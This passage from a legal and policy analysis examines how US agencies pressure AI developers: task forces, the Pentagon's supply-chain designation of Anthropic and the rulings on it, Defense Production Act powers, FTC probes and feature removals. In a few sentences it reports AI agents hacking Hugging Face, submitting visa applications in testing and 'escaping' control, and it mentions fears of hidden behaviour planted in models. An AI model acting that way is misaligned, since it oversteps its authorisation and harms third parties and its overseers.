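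The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them. They also require rather little, since a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The board committee may then have only a month of the auditor's work to consider.

### Two task forces

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15, and the 120-day period in the charter ends around February 12, 2027. The president's science advisers are to write the force's report on risks, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the force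 did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The leaders were more forceful in a message to AI companies that week, warning that late notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

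No federal law on AI requires developers to make such reports, and an executive task force can't create that duty by announcing it. The message is best understood as a threat. The task force's leaders did not name the power they would use, but Michael said that month that export controls were an appropriate way to keep developers in line.

The June directive followed a report of a jailbreak, so a developer that promptly reports one may give officials grounds to restrict its own model. If it doesn't report the jailbreak, officials may learn of it from someone else, as they did from Amazon, and treat the failure to report as a second offense. A reporting system would work better if developers knew in advance which findings would lead to a restriction and which would lead only to a repair.

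The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, can draw on federal prosecutors' power to bring criminal charges, but it has no new powers over AI models. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's targets are foreign governments and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. A developer that lied to its investors about a model's safety might fall into the last group. Declining a voluntary review, or serving a customer whom officials had not cleared, would not by itself put a developer in any of these groups.

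## Federal purchasing bans and the threat to compel supply

The federal government is also a customer of AI developers, and it doesn't need an AI law to choose its suppliers or set contract terms. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the administration tried to end the company's business with the whole government and with every defense contractor. Officials wanted fewer restrictions in February, whereas the June export order restricted two models over a gap in a safeguard.

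A purchasing ban is a poor way to recall a model, because everyone the ban doesn't cover can keep using it, as the public kept using Claude throughout this dispute. But a ban can make it expensive for a developer to keep a policy that officials dislike.

### Contract terms

An agency unhappy with a supplier can let a contract run out or end it early. If the supplier has committed fraud or another serious offense, the agency can debar it, which keeps it out of new federal contracts for a period. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond. Under a rule quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), other companies also generally can't give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 under a federal contract, except for off-the-shelf commercial products.

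Trump has also used contract terms to influence models' answers. His Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must put these principles into new contracts. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

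The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance that is mostly about documentation. Agencies ask vendors for their usage policies, summaries of how they built and tested the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. A developer can therefore meet much of the requirement through disclosure, which helps because people disagree about which answers are neutral.

Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. A developer can sell agencies a separate version and leave its public model unchanged, but a developer that wants to maintain only one model may change it for everyone.

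The Defense Department went further in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier could not forbid any use that the law allows. A supplier that objects can decline the contract, and the department can buy from someone else, without either side labeling the other a danger.

### What a supply-chain risk designation requires

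Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The differences between the two statutes largely explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

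| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| Systems | national security systems | covered information technology |
| Written findings | exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | the same |
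| Notice | to congressional committees | to the supplier, with a chance to respond, before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Both statutes let the department exclude a company as a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. A designation can therefore affect, for example, an aircraft maker's contract with Anthropic, but only for its work on the department's contracts. Neither statute lets the department forbid the aircraft maker to use Claude in its civilian business.

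The Justice Department accepted narrow limits on the section 3252 designation in the California case. Its lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Department of War prohibited this by other means.

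Section 4713 was rarely used before this dispute, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It requires a company to file any legal challenge within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Until the dispute, the department had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. These facts and most others about the dispute come from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the California case.

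National security agencies use a version of Claude called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire without a human decision. These limits were contract terms, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov or block an answer.

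In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not these two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

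The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute affected little of what it planned to do. It objected to a supplier deciding what the military may do. Anthropic could answer that a customer with no plans to use Claude in those ways loses little by promising not to. Neither side's position depended on whether anyone had misused Claude.

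Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

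This was a threat rather than a directive, since Anthropic had no duty to sign a new contract. The two penalties were also an odd pair, because compelling a company to supply a product treats the product as essential, while designating the company a supply-chain risk treats it as too dangerous to use. Lin took the combination as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth could have replied that the danger lay in the restrictions, and that compelling supply without them would remove it. But the government's lawyers later said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, a danger that would remain under compelled supply.

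On February 26, Amodei publicly refused the demand. He acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The bans

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time.

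A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic to keep its military contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the post. Companies still had reason to worry because the department could quietly stop giving contracts to those that ignored the post.

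Agencies obeyed Trump within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The personnel office blocked Claude, and a State Department message called for canceling everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei for the department, wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received his notices on March 4. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days.

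Michael argued in the memo that a hostile supplier could disable or alter a model during a military operation. Yet on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He may have been making a last attempt to avoid a break, or the designation may have been a bargaining tool. Either way, it is hard to believe he expected Amodei to sabotage the military.

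Anthropic said more than one hundred business customers asked what the bans meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work for the FDA. Anthropic gave its own estimate in a lawsuit that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. In the California case, it challenged the two social media posts and the section 3252 designation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

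She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. In her reading, Congress was concerned with covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term or asking awkward questions.

The department's factual case was also weak. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to deliver a new model, which the department and its contractors test before using. The government then shifted its argument from interference during an operation to the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future model. This worry has some basis, since testers can miss hidden behavior in a model, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model whose inner workings are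 obscure.

Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered alternatives. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the advance notice that due process requires.

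Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited too little law to support it. On one claim, she also ruled for five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude.

Her ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude. The department can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, but it can't use the section 3252 designation or tell contractors to avoid the company altogether.

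### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department gets AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

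On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk under the statute. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that the two sides had recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

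The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. Anthropic argued that the phrase should cover only acts with a bad motive, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority disagreed because "manipulate" can simply mean to control or arrange something. Training a model to refuse a task manipulates its design in that sense. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives.

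A practical argument for this reading is that a commander whose air defense system fails to fire faces the same danger whatever the supplier intended. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The reading has no obvious limit. Other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so their products would meet the same definition. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalize an American company for safety restrictions it had openly built in. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns of the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic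 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The requirement to find that no less intrusive measure is available could provide a limit, but only if courts examine that finding closely.

The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than it sounds. In the best-documented incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The disagreement about the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei told the department before the bans that Anthropic had no objection.

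The two courts also seem to disagree about what Anthropic can do. Lin wrote that it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to enforce contractual limits through training. They can both be right, because Anthropic can't alter a model that the department already has but could train the next one to refuse military targeting. If that is the danger, the department could have kept the old model while it tested the new one, or declined to install the new one.

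Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252, a narrower law. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. On due process, the D.C. Circuit found prompt notice after the decision sufficient.

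### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also disputes the majority's view that the department's procedural shortcuts were harmless because a response from the company would not have changed Hegseth's mind, reasoning that would let an official who has firmly made up his mind skip the hearing.

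The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The case was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

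The section 4713 designation is in force for now, so the Defense Department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The California injunction also stands, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports no further action in that case after the August ruling. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary order in March, but both sides asked the appeals court in San Francisco to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

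A civilian agency can therefore use Claude, and a defense contractor can use it for civilian customers. But the contractor has to find out whether any software it uses for the department includes Claude. Some companies may find it simpler to stop using Claude entirely, even though no law requires them to. The designation would then have some of the effect of Hegseth's broader ban.

### The Defense Production Act

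Hegseth never carried out his other threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply a model. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military could get what it needed from private industry. Three of its powers matter for AI.

The president can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work if he considers the contract necessary for national defense. Officials call such a contract a rated order. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information from companies. A person who willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

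An order for the existing Claude Gov would be the easiest to defend, because the Act covers products and services and Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity for all its customers, officials could require it to serve the military first. The Act protects a company from damages when it breaks another contract to comply.

Removing the two limits is harder. They were contract terms, so Anthropic could have removed them without changing Claude Gov. The government could argue that a power to compel a sale is useless if the seller can attach any condition it likes. Anthropic had applied both limits to the Pentagon from the beginning, so it could point to the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders, which let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government would answer that the phrase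 covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, not what the military does with its purchases.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would go further. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and a model without those refusals is arguably a new product. But the statute refers to anyone the president finds "capable" of performing the contract, and in March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors, a car maker, produce ventilators. That example only weakly supports the government's position, because General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators and did not fight the order in court.

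Retraining a model is also less predictable than making ventilators. A factory can build a ventilator to a specification and check that it works, but a developer that removes a model's refusals in one area may weaken them in others. Anthropic's stated objection was that Claude could not do the lethal task reliably. Officials could compel the company to try, but the retrained model might still be unreliable.

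The power to allocate is poorly suited to withdrawing a model from the public. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president has to find that a material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the military can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Those findings concern a shortage, so they don't fit a case where an official thinks a model is too dangerous for anyone to use.

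The information power is the only one of the three that a president has used on frontier models. In October 2023, Biden relied on it to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computational operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the weights, and the results of safety tests. Supporters saw the Act as a quick way to learn about a technology with military uses. Opponents said that Congress had written it to supply the armed forces, not to supervise private research. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A future president could issue a similar demand and might learn of a dangerous model before its release, but the reporting requirement would not oblige the company to delay that release.

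Congress made all three powers temporary. In 2018 it extended them to September 30, 2025, and after that date they have depended on further extensions. A developer that received an order would first have to check whether the relevant part of the Act was still in force. If it had lapsed, the military could still try section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, an older law that lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. That law mentions plants and mines, and the government would have to persuade a court that it also covers the weights of a language model.

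## Consumer-protection inquiries and the removal of single features

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer that sells nothing to the government and exports nothing, because the ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to almost any company that serves consumers. But the FTC has to investigate, and then settle with the company or win a case, before it can make the company change a product.

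Developers have removed single features much faster than that, sometimes within hours of an official's complaint. In the best-known cases, the complaint came from a senator, a state attorney general or a foreign regulator.

### What the FTC can do

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A developer that advertises a chatbot as safe for children when its own tests suggest otherwise risks a deception case. The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if the developer made no false statement, but it has to weigh the injury against the benefits, which are large and hard to measure for a general-purpose model.

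The FTC has two main ways to demand information. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a broad study, without pursuing a particular enforcement case (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). When it suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. Both are directives, but they only require the company to provide information, so it can keep selling the product while it collects the documents. If the company refuses to comply with a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

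Most FTC cases against companies end in a settlement called a consent order, which can last 20 years and usually requires regular reports or outside audits. If a company won't settle, the FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or sue in federal court. Its nearest equivalent to an emergency recall is a preliminary injunction, which it must ask a federal judge to grant.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. However, the FTC usually can't get them for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The company must have violated a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy, or an earlier order. A developer that signs a consent order can therefore face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each later violation of that order.

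The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had misled some customers about whether the feature was on. It had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

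In both cases the company had obtained or used the data improperly, and the FTC didn't want it to keep the benefit. That reasoning doesn't apply to a dangerous model that was lawfully trained. The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, is closer to that situation, because the FTC objected to what the company's facial recognition system did to people as well as to where the data came from. The system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

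No developer has had to delete a frontier model under an FTC order. Unlike the companies above, a frontier developer would probably fight such an order in court, because deletion would destroy a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The FTC also banned a single AI feature but later lifted the ban. Rytr, a small AI writing service, offered a tool that wrote customer reviews, and the FTC said the tool invented details that could deceive readers. A consent order of December 2024 barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that a tool isn't illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, calling it an undue burden on AI innovation. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review its earlier orders for such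 burdens.

### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All seven offer chatbots that can act as a friend or confidant, and the FTC wanted to know how they affect children and teenagers. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3–0 for the study. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) reports that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of such chatbots.

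The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch. It also asked what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The question about personal information could matter later, because the FTC has required deletion for misuse of children's data, among other violations. The orders did not require any company to change its chatbot.

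Studies of this kind usually end in a public report, often after a long wait. The FTC took almost four years to report on social media companies after sending its orders in December 2020, and about one year to report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Accounts of the FTC's next AI investigation, in the fall of 2026, cover some of its earlier inquiries but include no findings from the chatbot study.

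### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Unlike the chatbot study, it concerns possible violations of the law. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an unnamed person who said the agency would probably look at harm from rogue AI systems. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents that summer. The same person said the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure, so the hacking can't have been the only reason for the investigation.

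On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC's 2023 letter to OpenAI, about its handling of personal data and its development of models, was 20 pages long. Curi's source said the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said the agency planned to send demands to other AI organizations later and to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

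The choice of documents suggests a deception theory. If a developer told customers that it kept its agents under control while its incident reports described repeated escapes, the FTC could compare those statements with the reports. The theory is harder to apply to the incidents because many involved unreleased models in testing, which no consumer had bought or seen advertised.

An unfairness theory fits the incidents better in one way, because people cannot reasonably avoid being hacked by an AI agent they have never heard of. But the FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed that its models had visited Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and said they had reached only public information there. If so, it is hard to identify an injured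 consumer in that incident.

Ferguson's view of responsibility may also need refining. He told a Reuters event in September that he avoids treating AI tools as if they were people, and that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, the tool isn't the problem. This resembles his objection in the Rytr case. But the summer's incidents are troubling because the agents did things nobody had told them to do, so there is no dishonest user to blame. Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause, which would lead him to hold the developer responsible.

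The FTC confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation, and it has not publicly asked either company to withdraw a model or a feature. Developers still have reason to take the demands seriously. Congress designed the FTC as an independent commission, but since February 2025 Trump has claimed the power to supervise such agencies, and Ferguson also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Documents about a jailbreak could interest officials who can act faster than the FTC.

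Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They claim that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character Technologies, one of the seven companies in the FTC's study, runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. On October 29, 2025, seven weeks after the FTC's order, the company announced that users under 18, but not adults, would lose open-ended chat, the app's main attraction.

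Nobody is known to have ordered this change, and it is hard to single out one cause. The company said it had acted on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. It also faced several lawsuits over harm to children, including one about a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after conversations with a character. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) cites the lawsuits alongside the regulatory pressure. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and one day before the announcement, two U.S. senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors.

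The company phased the feature out over four weeks. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit, and set November 25 as the final date. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same date for the end of open-ended chat. The company offered teenagers other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

The four weeks also gave the company time to introduce age checks, using its own model and outside services such as Persona. Like Anthropic in June 2026, the company had to cut off one group of users without being able to tell for certain who was in that group. But it had set its own deadline and could tolerate some mistakes, so it didn't need to shut the service down for adults.

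The company still faced legal trouble after removing the feature. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told the court two days later that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale of the business or its user data would have to address. They had not sued over the sale or formally objected to it, but they reserved the right to do so.

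### Google removes Gemma from AI Studio

Google's case was much quicker, and one official's letter seems to have been the main trigger. Gemma is a family of small models whose weights Google publishes. Until the fall of 2025, anyone could also try Gemma on AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

A Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, examined informal pressure that officials had put on technology companies. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google executive about false accusations that Gemma had generated against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing the company. Blackburn then found that Gemma also generated a false story of sexual misconduct about her, with links to news articles that did not exist.

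She published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, October 31, demanding answers and telling the company to shut the model down until Google could control it. Hours later, Google announced that it was taking Gemma off AI Studio, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google did not mention the letter. It said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use Google had never intended.

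That explanation may be sincere, but given the timing, the letter probably played some part. Blackburn had no power to order the removal. A single senator can't fine a company, or subpoena it without a committee, but she can embarrass it in public and help write laws it dislikes.

Closing this one convenient way to reach Gemma also had almost no effect on Google's business. The model was as capable of inventing accusations as before, developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

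In a November 3 statement, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio After Senator Blackburn Accuses Model* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives. She wrote to Google again on November 21, complaining that it had failed to give a meaningful answer.

### xAI restricts Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos, and it posted the results publicly. Grok made more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature, according to a New York Times analysis in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

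On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but did not restrict what they could show. On January 14, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

The second restriction applied to Grok within X but not to the separate Grok app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, so it was narrower than some headlines suggested. X promised to block such editing in every Grok product only in countries where it is illegal. TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that users could easily get around the restriction.

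The country-by-country block suggests that binding law affected X's decision. The company promised to block the images across its products in places where a law prohibited them, but left its own app unchanged in other places. Some of the strongest legal pressure came from abroad. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

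California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, hours before X's second set of limits, and urged xAI to take immediate action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). He sent a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. The letter can't have caused those limits, which X had announced two days earlier, and Bonta acknowledged the steps the company had taken.

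Bonta's letter to xAI was closer to a warning letter, although The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) calls it an order. Bonta said xAI was breaking existing state laws, including one on sexual deepfakes that had taken effect two weeks earlier, but he would have needed to get an order from a court.

Three Democratic senators tried to pressure X through Apple and Google. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that they asked both companies to remove X from their app stores for breaking the stores' terms of service. Removal could have hurt X far more than losing a single feature.

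The federal executive applied little pressure in January. In the same week, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The FTC has since gained the power to enforce a requirement of the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But a platform can comply by removing individual images, without switching off the tool that made them.

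### Later cases and a federal demand

Cuthbertson (2026), in *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*, reports that Chinese authorities cracked down on companion apps in July 2026, and that ByteDance and Alibaba disabled customized agents and humanlike tools to comply. Both companies were following binding rules for a whole industry, so their response is weak evidence of how a company reacts to informal pressure.

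Apple removed an entire companion app, Talkie, from its store that fall, after journalists found that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. No official is known to have asked for the removal, but it shows why the senators wrote to the app stores about X, since a store can block new downloads of an app without the developer's consent.

More recently, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026. According to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, they want chatbots to refuse to explain, for example, how to build an untraceable gun. They also want a "crisis protocol" for users who mention guns and show violent or suicidal intent, which would apply even if the user called the conversation role play. The companies could do most of this by tightening safeguards rather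 than removing a feature, but it is too early to say whether they will.

None of the feature withdrawals by Character.AI, Google, xAI and the Chinese companies began with a letter from a federal executive official. These withdrawals show how developers respond to pressure, but not what federal officials may lawfully order. Anthropic's stricter classifier for Fable 5 did follow a federal directive, but it changed a safeguard rather than removing a feature.

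The White House task force made a specific demand in October 2026 over 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted in testing. Clayton, the head of the task force, said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repetition, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A week earlier, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) had described the broader demand for incident reports as a mandate, but the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory when Clayton spoke. He did not ask Anthropic to withdraw anything, and there was no public feature to switch off because the agents had been running in the company's own tests.

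## When pressure becomes unlawful coercion, and what courts can review

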